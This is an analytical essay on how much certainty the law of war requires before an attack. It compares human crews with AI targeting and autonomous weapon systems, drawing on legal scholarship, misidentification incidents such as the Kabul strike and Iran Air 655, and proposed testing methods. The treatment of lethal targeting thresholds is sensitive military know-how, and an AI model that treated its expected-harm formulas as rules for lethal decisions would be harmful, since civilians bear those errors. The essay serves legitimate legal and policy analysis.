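The lowest standard allows gunners to fire, as they often do, at places where enemy doctrine and terrain suggest a battery will be, even though no one has seen it there. A higher standard would in effect end this practice, and if the place really is empty, a mistake mostly wastes ammunition.

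Corn's standard for civilian property is harder to defend. An attacker who sees only a fair probability that soldiers occupy a house is in doubt, and Article 52(3) then requires the attacker to presume that they do not. The scale also gives little help with a vehicle that could be either enemy equipment or civilian property, because a commander would have to know which it was before choosing the standard.

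Corn's labels have no numerical values either. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage because it depends on all the circumstances. Corn considers this flexibility an advantage and concedes that no legal test can remove subjective judgement from targeting.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects on moral grounds to what he calls the balancing approach, in which the required certainty depends on the costs of each kind of error. If only those costs counted, a great enough danger could justify shooting someone who was probably a civilian. Haque therefore sets a minimum. A soldier may not intentionally kill anyone the soldier believes to be a civilian, or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty still varies with the costs of error, but Haque gives extra weight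 to the harm of killing a civilian because he considers killing morally worse than allowing someone to die.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, keeps a minimum level of certainty but would define it as a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a test that depends on beliefs is hard to apply. It also argues that Haque counts the difference between killing and letting die twice, once in setting the minimum and again above it. It adds that, even if he does not, the difference matters little where soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

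Other scholars reject a single threshold. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that a fixed threshold of certainty does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. John Merriam, whom Corn quotes in his later article, describes reasonableness as dependent on the context of the decision, so the same degree of certainty may be enough for one attack and too little for another.

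### Does the threshold move?

These writers accept that the certainty required can vary. The US Manual also allows for this, and lists the circumstances that affect what is reasonable: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage expected. Britain's declaration likewise takes into account the safety of the commander's troops. The main dispute is whether there is a minimum level of certainty that applies however great the danger.

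An Israeli soldier's account of the war in Lebanon, which Corn reproduces in a footnote, shows why the floor matters. Four men with rocket-propelled grenades had approached the soldier's unit in a car and killed three of his friends. Five minutes later, the unit fired on another car that came towards them without a white flag. It was carrying a family with three children. The soldier said, "I cried, but I couldn't take the chance."

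His explanation concerns only the risk of holding fire. On a pure balancing approach, a high enough risk could justify the shots. Haque's minimum also requires that the soldiers reasonably believed the people in the second car were fighters. The earlier attack gave them some reason to think so, since it had shown how the enemy was using cars, but fear of another attack could not by itself make that belief reasonable. An investigator would want to know how many ordinary cars used the road, and whether the soldiers had time to signal or fire a warning shot.

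### The same belief in two situations

Suppose a drone finds a lorry with a long, covered load parked on a farm track, away from any houses. The commander thinks there is a 70% chance that it is a rocket launcher and a 30% chance that it is a farmer's lorry carrying irrigation pipes. Someone is sitting in the cab.

In the first situation, the commander has an hour. Nothing suggests that a launch is near, the drone has plenty of fuel, and a patrol on the next hill could look under the cover from another angle. Firing now would breach the duty to verify the target, because an easy check is available. The commander should have the patrol look first, which might raise the belief to 95% or reduce it to 5%.

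In the second situation, the commander receives reliable intelligence that a launcher somewhere in the district will fire on a crowded base within a minute. The intelligence does not identify the vehicle, so the belief about this lorry remains at 70%. If the drone had seen a launch tube rising from the lorry, the belief would be much higher and the decision easier. The patrol can't reach its viewpoint in time, so no further check is feasible. All the Manual's factors except the risk to whoever is in the cab now favour an attack.

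A commander who fires at this point has a good defence under the Manual, and satisfies Haque's minimum if the 70% belief is reasonable. The commander could cite the danger to the base under the British declaration, although a 30% chance of killing a farmer might well count as substantial doubt. The ICRC commentary requires certainty, which would weigh against the strike if that requirement extends to lorries. The attack is probably lawful, but lawyers could reasonably disagree.

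The defence weakens if the commander had the lorry under observation for an hour and never asked the patrol to look. The check would then be impossible only because the commander had neglected it earlier.

### Why a fixed number fails

A fixed threshold of 70% or less would allow the commander to fire in both situations, and a higher threshold would forbid it in both. No fixed threshold can therefore be right if the attack is unlawful when the commander has an hour but lawful when the launch is a minute away.

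The threshold could depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the lorry is a launcher, *F* the harm of striking a farmer's lorry, and *M* the harm of letting a real launcher fire. Firing has a lower expected harm than holding fire when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so *p* must exceed *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If striking the farmer's lorry is three times as bad as letting the launcher fire, the threshold rises to 75%, and a commander who is 70% certain must hold fire. If letting the launcher fire is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%.

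Haque's minimum would forbid the 20% result, since the commander would be firing at a lorry that probably belonged to a farmer. A minimum would solve that problem, but somebody would still have to choose values for *F* and *M*, and the law provides no scale for doing so. Two conscientious commanders could choose different values and reach opposite decisions.

The formula also compares firing only with holding fire, so it leaves out the deciding option in the first situation, which is to look again. If another look has almost no downside and will settle the matter, it is better than firing, whether the commander is 70% or 95% certain.

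A percentage also doesn't show what information it is based on. If seven in ten men in a village were fighters, a commander could assign a 70% probability to each man knowing only his age and sex. Whether or not that statistic could ever be enough to justify an attack, it is a much weaker basis than having watched a particular man carry rockets to a launcher.

A number can still serve as a minimum. A weapons reviewer might require that nobody attack an apparent civilian unless the evidence makes it more likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities, which is the level Corn proposes for combat zones. Meeting that minimum would not be enough to make an attack lawful, because the commander would still have to make any remaining feasible check. An autonomous weapon programmed to fire at 70% certainty would strike the lorry in both situations, unless its designers had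 also programmed it to check again whenever time allowed.

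## Measuring how well people do the same task

A commander who feels 70% sure that a covered lorry is a rocket launcher may be right about such lorries seven times in ten, or much less often. To find out, testers have to record many such judgements and check each against the truth. The same records give a weapons reviewer a human baseline to compare the machine with, provided the people are tested in the conditions the machine will face.

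### What a fair test needs

In *Beyond the Ban*, an article on whether machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers, Trabucco and Heller suggest breaking each legal rule into the separate judgements it requires and measuring people and machines on each one. Their example is a truck of building supplies parked where enemy forces are operating. To leave it alone, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, not a gun emplacement; a truck, not a tank; civilian, not military; and loaded with building supplies, not ammunition. A single score would not show which of these judgements people get wrong. Most crews would probably get the early ones right, but the last depends on what is under the cover.

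The people and the software need the same information. If a crew watches live video for an hour and the software gets one still image, the result mostly reflects the crew's extra information. But a real crew also hears the radio and may remember a truck it saw the day before, and removing that context makes people look worse than they are. Testers can avoid this problem by running two versions of the test. In one, the crew and the software see only the same images, which isolates recognition. In the other, each has everything it would have on a mission.

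Time pressure and tiredness also affect how well people perform. If the force works twelve-hour shifts with constant radio traffic, testers should take some measurements in the twelfth hour with the radio on. Snow, dust and camouflage netting can make the machine perform worse, so testers should measure both people and the machine in those conditions too.

The mix of vehicles in the test also affects the result. Trabucco and Heller cite research finding that gunners who expect to see the enemy tend to assume an unknown vehicle is hostile. A test in which half the vehicles are targets encourages that expectation, so the proportion of targets should be similar to what the force will encounter where it uses the system.

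Finally, the testers must know the right answers. On a range this is easy, because staff parked the vehicles. With images from real operations, analysts usually have to decide what each image shows, so a crew's score partly measures whether it agrees with the analysts, and a mistake they both make counts as correct.

### Which people to compare with

The average soldier, the best-trained crew and the law's reasonable commander would each give a different baseline. Shooting skill, for example, can vary widely among soldiers. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* cites a US Army study of 2,000 soldiers in a simulation resembling combat. Only 7% reached the expert level, which takes 36 hits out of 40, and a quarter fell short of the 23 hits needed for the lowest grade.

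Training does not make such a clear difference in every task. Heller also describes an experiment in which naval air-defence officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. Experienced officers and novices both ignored base rates, let the order of the evidence sway them and remembered more of what supported their conclusions.

Suppose testers add an average crew and a top crew to the earlier hypothetical case, with its 20 rocket launchers and 980 civilian lorries.

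| Who examines the vehicles | Launchers flagged, out of 20 | Civilian lorries flagged, out of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average crew | 16 | 39 |
| Best-trained crew | 19 | 5 |
| AI decision system | 19 | 10 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the system raises a quarter as many false alarms as ordinary soldiers do, and a critic could truthfully reply that it flags twice as many civilian lorries as a good crew does.

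The system should first be compared with the crew it would replace, because that shows whether civilians would be better or worse off after the change. But the duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible, so a force that could assign its best crew to the job should not rely on a comparison with an average one. Even when there are too few of the best people to do all the work, their score shows what a person can achieve with the same images.

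The reasonable commander exists only as a legal standard, so nobody can measure how one performs. The average soldier is a poor substitute because most people in a group may behave unreasonably. In a Norwegian study that Heller cites, 59% of severely sleep-deprived military cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants. A baseline built on those cadets would count this willingness as normal human performance, though a court would be more likely to ask why anyone gave the order.

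A panel could stand in for the reasonable commander. Testers would give experienced officers and military lawyers the same information the real commander received, in the same order, and ask each of them separately whether to attack, hold fire or check again. To respect the hindsight rule, panel members must not know how the strike turned out. Some should come from outside the force that carried out the strike, which would partly answer the complaint that the military judges itself.

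If nearly all the experts on a panel agree, testers can use their answer as the reference. If the experts disagree, as they tend to about whether harm is excessive, testers should report the disagreement rather than choose one answer. Even a unanimous answer is an approximation, because it comes from particular people who were not in danger when they decided.

### How soldiers misidentify civilians

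In a 2018 study published by CNA, a US research organisation that analyses military operations, Larry Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Soldiers hit the people they meant to hit, but were wrong about who those people were. This surprised the military, which had assumed that civilians were dying because they were near genuine targets. Its early attempts to reduce the harm failed partly because of that assumption.

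Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on about 2,000 incidents from several wars and divided misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, soldiers mistake someone's appearance or behaviour for a threat. In a misassociation, they attach correct information to the wrong person or vehicle, for example when a drone crew loses the car it is following and starts following a similar one.

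Lewis's 2018 study describes a clear case of misperception. On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw a group digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which the enemy had attacked them before. The soldiers had been attacked every day for a week. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the shoulder. They were girls cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers killed one girl and wounded four.

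In Uruzgan province in 2010, the error grew as information passed from one person to the next. Imagery analysts watching drone video of a convoy reported children, but the drone crew described the convoy to troops on the ground in more threatening terms, and the troops never heard about the children. The attack on the convoy caused 23 civilian casualties. Testing only the analysts would have produced a high baseline, so a test has to cover the whole chain that leads to the decision.

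The "about half" figure is the share of the harm that began with a misidentification. It is not an error rate, because it does not show how many correct identifications soldiers made for every wrong one. Friendly fire figures have the same weakness, although the truth is easier to establish because an army knows who its own soldiers are. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%. In the 1991 Gulf War it accounted for 24%, according to Trabucco and Heller. Such percentages also rise when the enemy inflicts fewer losses, even if soldiers make no more mistakes.

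A true rate divides mistakes by opportunities. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that CNA calculated one for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes. In January 2011 its analysts noticed the rates rising for several types of operation. They warned headquarters, which changed its practices, and the rates came back down. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the rate also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a reviewer should not compare a system's record over open desert with a crew's record in a city.

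### Who marks the answers

*Mistakes in War*, by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, shows how much the recorded causes and casualties of air strikes depend on who investigates them. Khan sued the US military for its assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and obtained more than 1,300, covering September 2014 to January 2018. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the cases that the military accepted as credible, but was a major factor at 17% of the casualty sites that the New York Times visited. The military acknowledged dead or injured children in 27% of credible cases, compared with 62% in the New York Times sample.

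The visited sites may not have been typical, so 17% may not be the true figure either. But a fourfold gap could change the result of a comparison with a machine. The authors also think their own count is too low, because they relied on cases where the military had accepted that civilians were probably harmed, and reporters have often found civilian deaths in cases it had dismissed.

In one case, planners identified two houses in Mosul as an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because men outside opened and closed a gate for arriving vehicles. The planners saw no weapons, but this didn't change their view because Islamic State fighters often hid theirs. The strike killed four civilians. An equipment error left reviewers with no video to check.

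These percentages aren't directly comparable with CNA's "about half" because they measure different things. Many of the incidents in CNA's work involved ground troops who thought they were under threat, whereas Khan's records cover only air strikes. The Times also counted failure to notice civilians near a target as a separate cause, and found it in 37% of the cases at the sites it visited.

### Iran Air 655 and the Kabul strike

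On 3 July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending, as an attacker might. According to one analysis that Heller cites, the captain had tentatively assumed that the aircraft was hostile and disregarded the possibility that it was civilian, although members of the crew raised it more than once. The radar would have passed a test on its own, and the same crew might have read the display correctly in calm conditions.

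US forces had more than a few seconds to decide before their strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. They expected an Islamic State bomb in a car of a certain make and model, and their drone operators watched such a car as it drove around the city. They mistook ordinary actions for signs of a plot, including someone "gingerly loading" a package, a stop at a Taliban checkpoint and the closing of a gate. The strike killed the driver, who worked for a US charity, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

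Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military counted visits to suspicious places as evidence against a driver but had no matching process for places that suggested innocence, such as the charity's office. The military first announced that it had stopped a suicide bomber, but news reports then showed otherwise. Without those reports, the military might have recorded the strike as a correct identification.

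### Stress, fatigue and expectation

Experiments can show more directly why such errors happen. Heller cites dozens of experiments to argue that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. He expects machines to eventually follow the law better than people do.

Several studies concern decisions to shoot. Making police officers anxious almost doubled their rate of wrong responses, to nearly 20%, and they shot about one in five surrendering suspects. In another experiment, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to fire at a target by mistake. Anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%.

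Expectations also distort recognition. Military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after researchers showed them pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system who received conflicting signs about an aircraft made different decisions depending on which came first.

The experiments establish causes better than combat records can, because the researchers changed one condition and held the others steady. They are weaker as a baseline, because some of the subjects were police officers or students and some of the tasks tested aim, not identification. A 16% increase in a very low error rate still leaves a low error rate. Heller was also arguing against an idealised view of soldiers, so he had little reason to collect studies in which people did well.

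He doubts that training can help much, and cites pessimistic US and Canadian military reviews of attempts to teach soldiers to overcome bias. Yet CNA's records show that people's results can improve. After the NATO-led force in Afghanistan began changing its guidance and procedures in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year, with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Both findings can be true because the force moved some of the work, such as establishing what normal civilian life looked like, to an earlier stage, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. It did not try to cure them of bias. Testers should therefore measure crews working under the force's best procedures, and repeat the measurement when those procedures change.

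### People against machines

The best-known direct comparison concerns Project Maven. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow.

Those figures predate two more years of development, so nobody should use them to describe the current software. They were also an incomplete benchmark, because they show how often the soldiers and the software recognised a tank but not how often they mistook a tractor for one, which matters more to civilians. The third figure shows that the software performed poorly in snow, but unless the soldiers also worked in snow, it doesn't show that people would have done better. The figures also concern tanks, which, like rocket launchers, are easy cases in law.

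Public figures for other systems often report only the machine's performance. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Chinese software that reportedly identified US military aircraft on runways with 92% accuracy. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. Neither figure shows whether the machine is better than people. Finding out would require trained analysts to look at the same runways and guards to watch the same doorway.

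Newer public evidence has not filled this gap. Neither the official figures on Maven's use against Iran in 2026 nor the Swedish drone trial compared the system with people. A reviewer who needs a current comparison will have to get it from the force that owns the system or test the system against people themselves.

### Can anyone compare them without statistics?

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, doubts that such comparisons mean much. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to Heller, she asks how anyone can compare AI errors with human ones if there are no statistics on human targeting errors, and whether a comparison can be meaningful without clear benchmarks for human decisions. She adds that secrecy makes the problem worse, and that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data that may not resemble the next battle.

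She is right about the published record. CNA's shares lack the denominator needed to calculate an error rate, Khan's records cover only reported harm in one air campaign, and the laboratory studies measure something narrower than targeting. Current public evidence does not support the claim that an AI system makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do in war.

But missing statistics are a reason to collect some, and exercises can supply many of them.

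| Part of the task | What an exercise can measure | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling a launcher from a civilian lorry | Both kinds of error, since staff know what each vehicle is | Deceptions that nobody thought to stage |
| Following one vehicle among similar ones | How often the crew or software switches to the wrong one | Little, if the watch lasts as long as a real one |
| Noticing civilians near a target | How many role-players each side spots, and how soon | Families who have hidden indoors for days |
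| Telling a fighter from a civilian by behaviour | Agreement with the roles that the actors were given | Real behaviour that the scriptwriter did not imagine |
| Deciding while afraid, angry or exhausted | The effects of lost sleep, noise and deadlines | The fear of being killed |
| Weighing civilian harm against military advantage | How far people agree with one another | A correct answer to score them against |

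Exercises can come closer to combat conditions than tests on a screen in a quiet room. Heller describes tests of US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs after lack of sleep, extreme weather, hard physical activity and verbal abuse from superiors. These conditions impaired their attention, memory and reasoning more than drunkenness would have. Researchers could give crews a target-identification task at the end of such an exercise and give the software the same task.

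Bo also argues that comparing machines and people on compliance with the law treats an algorithm's output as if it were human judgement, although distinction and proportionality require people to evaluate a situation as well as recognise what is in it. Better statistics would not answer this objection. The lower rows of the table support her point. Beating every crew at spotting launchers does not show that a system can judge whether a man digging beside a road is laying a bomb or clearing a drain.

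Exercises cannot show how often crews attack the wrong people in a real war, so an armed force has to investigate its own strikes. Most of the US assessments that Khan obtained began with an outside complaint, usually from the monitoring group Airwars, so a strike that nobody reported could count as a success by default. Investigators could instead draw a random sample from all strikes, reported or not, and establish who was hit, with evidence from the ground where they can reach it. Doing the same for strikes that relied on an AI decision system, in similar places and against similar targets, would provide the comparison that Bo finds missing.

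## Whether the machine should approximate, match or exceed the human

Once a force has measured its crews and its AI decision system on the same task, a reviewer has to decide how well the system must perform relative to the crews. In the hypothetical case of 980 civilian lorries, the average crew wrongly flagged 39, the system 10 and the best-trained crew 5. The system exceeds the average crew but only approximates the best one, so whether it passes depends on the level the reviewer chooses. Additional Protocol I does not set that level. The arguments for each level start from what the Protocol requires of an attacker, and they lead to different answers in an empty desert, in a city and in a campaign of several hundred strikes a day.

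### When a weaker system is good enough

The law of war has never required weapons to tell civilians from soldiers. An artillery shell cannot do it, so the duty falls on the people who fire it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) apply this to autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop*. They argue that a weapon is not unlawful in itself if a force could, in some circumstances, use it without putting civilians at excessive risk.

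Schmitt and Thurnher compare autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a chosen target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful even though the cities contained military objects. Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes. A system that wrongly flags 30% of civilian vehicles would flag 294 of the 980 lorries, but none where there are no lorries. They add that the user must be able to confine the weapon to such a place, and arguably to a set period, because few places stay free of civilians for long.

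Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, extends the argument to places where civilians are present. In his example, an enemy command centre stands in a city, with five to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries inside and a few dozen office workers next door. Wood assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger the neighbours, and a small armed drone, which recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians.

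The drone and the bomb would both satisfy proportionality, but attackers must also minimise civilian harm. Wood concludes that the law requires the attacker to use the drone instead of the bomb. The law can therefore require the use of a system even if it is poor at telling a cleaner from a gunman.

Critics can object that the drone singles out the cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her because she is inside a target. Singling out a civilian looks like a breach of the principle of distinction, which no military advantage can justify. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre. He argues that the drone cannot commit an attack of its own because it only carries out a process the attacker started, and that the bomb has even less ability to spare the cleaner.

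This reply depends on the building being a lawful target. If the force sent the same drone into a market to look for fighters, it would have no command centre to attack, and each person it shot would look much more like the object of an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher are stricter about such cases and consider an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities indiscriminate by nature unless it can distinguish civilians from combatants.

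Wood's example also gives the attacker only two options. If the force had a similar drone that a soldier steered by video link, the soldier would probably recognise the mop, and the reasoning that favoured the autonomous drone over the bomb would favour the steered drone over the autonomous one. Schmitt and Thurnher state the general rule that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would be expected to cause less civilian harm, without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. How well an autonomous weapon must perform therefore depends on what else the force has available, and a use that is lawful today may become unlawful when the force acquires a better weapon.

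The user also has to know how the system fails. Wood asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission rather than in general. Some anti-tank weapons search for engine noise or ground vibration and can mistake construction or farm machinery for a tank. A commander who knows this can avoid using them near a building site, but would not know to do so if told only that the weapons were 90% accurate.

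### The same rule for people and machines

The Protocol places its duties on those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC takes this to mean that users of an autonomous weapon must ensure every strike it could make is lawful, "whoever or whatever may trigger" it. On this view, a state cannot excuse a machine's mistake if it would not excuse the same mistake by a soldier.

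Schmitt and Thurnher use the same principle to argue against stricter standards, writing that "more may not be asked of autonomous weapon systems than of human-operated systems". Critics had argued that enemies could fool a machine by hiding their weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have fooled soldiers this way for centuries, and that outlawing every weapon an enemy can deceive would reward the deception. They add that pilots already fire at aircraft too distant to see, and that seeing a target does not guarantee identifying it correctly. In 1994, US fighter pilots flew close past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the legal standard for both people and machines is reasonableness, not perfection.

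One proposed test for doubtful targets is whether a reasonable attacker with all the information available to the weapon would hold fire. If so, the weapon should too.

This test compares individual decisions, whereas a human baseline compares totals, so a system can meet the baseline and still fail the test. Suppose the system and a crew each wrongly flag 20 of the 980 lorries. The crew's 20 were half hidden by trees at dusk, but the system's 20 include several hay lorries on an open road at noon, because it confuses their long loads with launch tubes. No reasonable attacker would have fired at the hay lorries. A reviewer who chooses matching as the benchmark therefore has to check which lorries the system gets wrong as well as how many.

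The test has its own weakness, because the imagined attacker has only the information available to the weapon. A system with a poor camera might pass because anyone using it would have made the same mistake. Schmitt and Thurnher partly address this through the duty to verify targets. The attacker must use every sensor that would make identification more reliable, and must not rely on the weapon alone if, for example, a surveillance drone could feasibly help. They also cite air warfare experts' suggestion that an autonomous weapon's sensors should be at least comparable to those of a manned or remotely piloted aircraft.

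A system that matches the human error rate may still leave civilians worse off if it lets a force attack more often. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets that the United States struck in Iran in 2026 were wrong. If 2% were, 260 targets were wrong. A slower force with the same error rate that struck 1,300 targets would have hit 26 wrong ones. Even if software had halved the faster force's error rate, that force would still have hit 130. The extra strikes might shorten the war, or the slower force might eventually have hit the same targets, but an error rate per strike doesn't measure either possibility.

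### Reasons to demand more

A second crew can catch many of the first crew's errors because two crews seldom make exactly the same mistakes, but two copies of the same software looking at the same image will normally make the same mistake. In the original hypothetical case, a crew wrongly flagged 2% of the civilian lorries and the system 1%. The table shows what happens if the force attacks only vehicles flagged by both of two separate crews, or by both of two copies of the system. It assumes that the crews' errors are unrelated.

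| Who checks the 980 civilian lorries | Wrongly flagged after one check | Wrongly flagged after two checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human crews | About 20 | 0.4 on average |
| Copies of the system | About 10 | About 10 |

The system raises half as many false alarms as the crews before double-checking, but 25 times as many after it. The real gap would be smaller, because crews share training and expectations, and two copies of the software might see a lorry from different angles. Shared faults are also a problem without double-checking, because a crew that confuses hay lorries with launchers endangers civilians in one district, while software with the same fault endangers them wherever the force has installed it.

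One response is to require the system to beat people by a margin, but to equal two independent crews it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, a fiftieth of a single crew's rate. It would be easier to have a crew check the system's flags. If their errors were unrelated, only about 0.02% of civilian lorries would be wrongly flagged by both, though this advantage disappears if the crew accepts whatever the system shows it. Shared faults are also easier to correct once found, because engineers can update every copy of the system, whereas officers would have to retrain every crew.

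An unmanned system doesn't need to protect its own life. Danger to a commander's own troops can make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. If the enemy can destroy only a machine, that danger matters much less, and the machine can wait for better evidence. For wars where fighters wear no uniform, Wood describes a cautious system that would treat each person as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that the person was taking part in the fighting. Such a system would miss many lookouts and bomb-layers. The argument for waiting is also weaker when the machine is guarding people, since delay puts them in danger.

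People may also forgive machines less. Marta Bo notes in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that studies of medical errors have found less tolerance for mistakes by AI than for mistakes by people. The harm to victims is the same whoever makes the mistake. Trabucco and Heller argue that banning machines that complied with the law better than soldiers would mean preferring more deaths to fewer because humans were doing the killing. Public intolerance is therefore a weak legal argument for requiring machines to outperform humans by a margin. It may still matter to a government that wants to keep using a system after a widely reported mistake.

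Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, argue in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that when technology makes more precautions feasible, it can raise the standard for judging the armed force that has it. They cite, for example, the Pentagon's report that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97% in an army exercise. They caution that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time does not by itself make the information more accurate. If the figure is right, though, a check that used to take an hour would take about two minutes, and a commander who skipped it for lack of time would have a much weaker excuse.

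This argument applies to everyone in the force who can use the tool, including crews who choose targets without AI. It therefore supports raising the human baseline as equipment improves, more than it supports a fixed margin between people and machines.

Requiring a system to outperform humans by a margin can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a reviewer requires a system to make no more than half as many false alarms as the crew it would replace. If the crew wrongly flags 39 lorries and the system 25, the system fails and the force keeps using the crew, with its higher error rate. Schmitt and Thurnher make this point about a complete ban on autonomous weapons, under which an attacker could still lawfully use a human-controlled system even where an autonomous one would have put fewer civilians at risk.

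The margin could instead depend on how widely the force plans to use the system. A single copy that a crew supervises closely in one district might only have to match that crew. The same software in hundreds of drones, making hundreds of proposals a day, would need a margin large enough to allow for repeated faults and the greater number of attacks.

### Approving the machine before the battle

Trabucco and Heller treat whether people or machines comply better as a research question, to be answered separately for each kind of situation. Researchers would measure people and machines on every judgement that a legal rule requires, then estimate how far each could improve and map the situations in which each does better. Trabucco and Heller expect that machines will eventually do better in at least some situations.

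Because an attacker must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, Trabucco and Heller argue that a state able to use either soldiers or a machine would have to use whichever was more likely to comply with the law of war. That would be the machine in some situations and soldiers in others. Where a machine's judgement is weak, they suggest restricting it to categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. Estimates of future improvement can help a government decide which research to fund, but a weapons reviewer can approve a system only on its current performance.

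In a later article, Heller also rejects the idea that a person must supervise each attack. Supervisors of autonomous weapons face much of the same pressure as soldiers. They may also trust the machine too little or too much, and research suggests that overtrust gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. As an example of too little trust, Heller cites the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, who distrusted a new navigation system because it was glitchy, before the ship collided with a tanker in 2017. Supervisors also struggle to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and no one could follow every choice made by a large swarm of drones.

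Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They would have time to think carefully, while people in combat have to rely on quick intuition. Heller expects machines to become better than soldiers, but he would require a weapon only to match them to be approved.

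People who certify a weapon in calm conditions have a disadvantage, because they decide before anyone has seen the particular target. This matters little for an enemy radar, which will still be a radar when the weapon arrives. It matters much more for a utility truck that carries soldiers in the morning and families in the afternoon. An exhausted soldier who can see the families may make a better decision than a rested reviewer who approved attacks on such trucks a month earlier.

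Heller does not claim that current autonomous weapons comply as well as soldiers, or that they certainly will one day. The objection he finds most persuasive is that these weapons, however accurate, may make it easier for a democratic government to start a war, because fewer of its soldiers would die. He adds that civilian deaths on the other side also reduce public support for war, so weapons that kill fewer civilians could remove another restraint. If a machine halved civilian deaths in each war but made wars twice as common, the total number of civilian deaths would stay the same.

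He calls this a tragedy, because making war more humane and ending war are both right but conflict with each other. He does not think it justifies a ban, since the same objection applies to high-altitude bombers and sniper rifles. Testing a weapon's accuracy cannot settle the question, which is one for governments and voters.

### Why some reject the comparison

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, deals with decision-support systems. The organisation fears that protection for civilians will decline as states accept less human judgement and "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states make their systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and limit the speed and number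 of proposals to what users can properly consider.

The briefing's main example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to name tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. According to +972 Magazine, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the person was male, although they knew the system was sometimes wrong. Even if it had been wrong no more often than a human analyst, the objection would remain that nobody had properly assessed whether each person was a lawful target.

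Bo makes a related objection, drawing on the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, that the comparison mistakes an algorithm's output for human judgement. Bo adds that armed forces mostly combine people and machines, and each affects the other's errors. Programmers choose the training data and categories, and the software then shapes what an officer sees and how quickly the officer decides. She also asks what error rate, such as 50% or 70%, would make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, a question on which states have never agreed.

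How far these objections succeed depends on whether the law requires only lawful results or also a person's evaluation, the disagreement described at the start. Supporters of AI can point out that soldiers often fire without examining each target. Pilots launch missiles at distant aircraft based on a radar track, and gunners shell places where they expect an enemy battery to be. Supporters can then argue that if people can make the legal judgement in advance about a class of targets, a person using software should be able to do the same. This argument is convincing for warships and radars, which remain military whatever they are doing, but much less so for people, who may be civilians, fighters or wounded within the same hour.

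Performance matters even to those who reject the comparison between machines and humans. An officer who carefully evaluates false information may still approve an attack on a family. Human Rights Watch demands reliable systems, but denies that good performance is enough.

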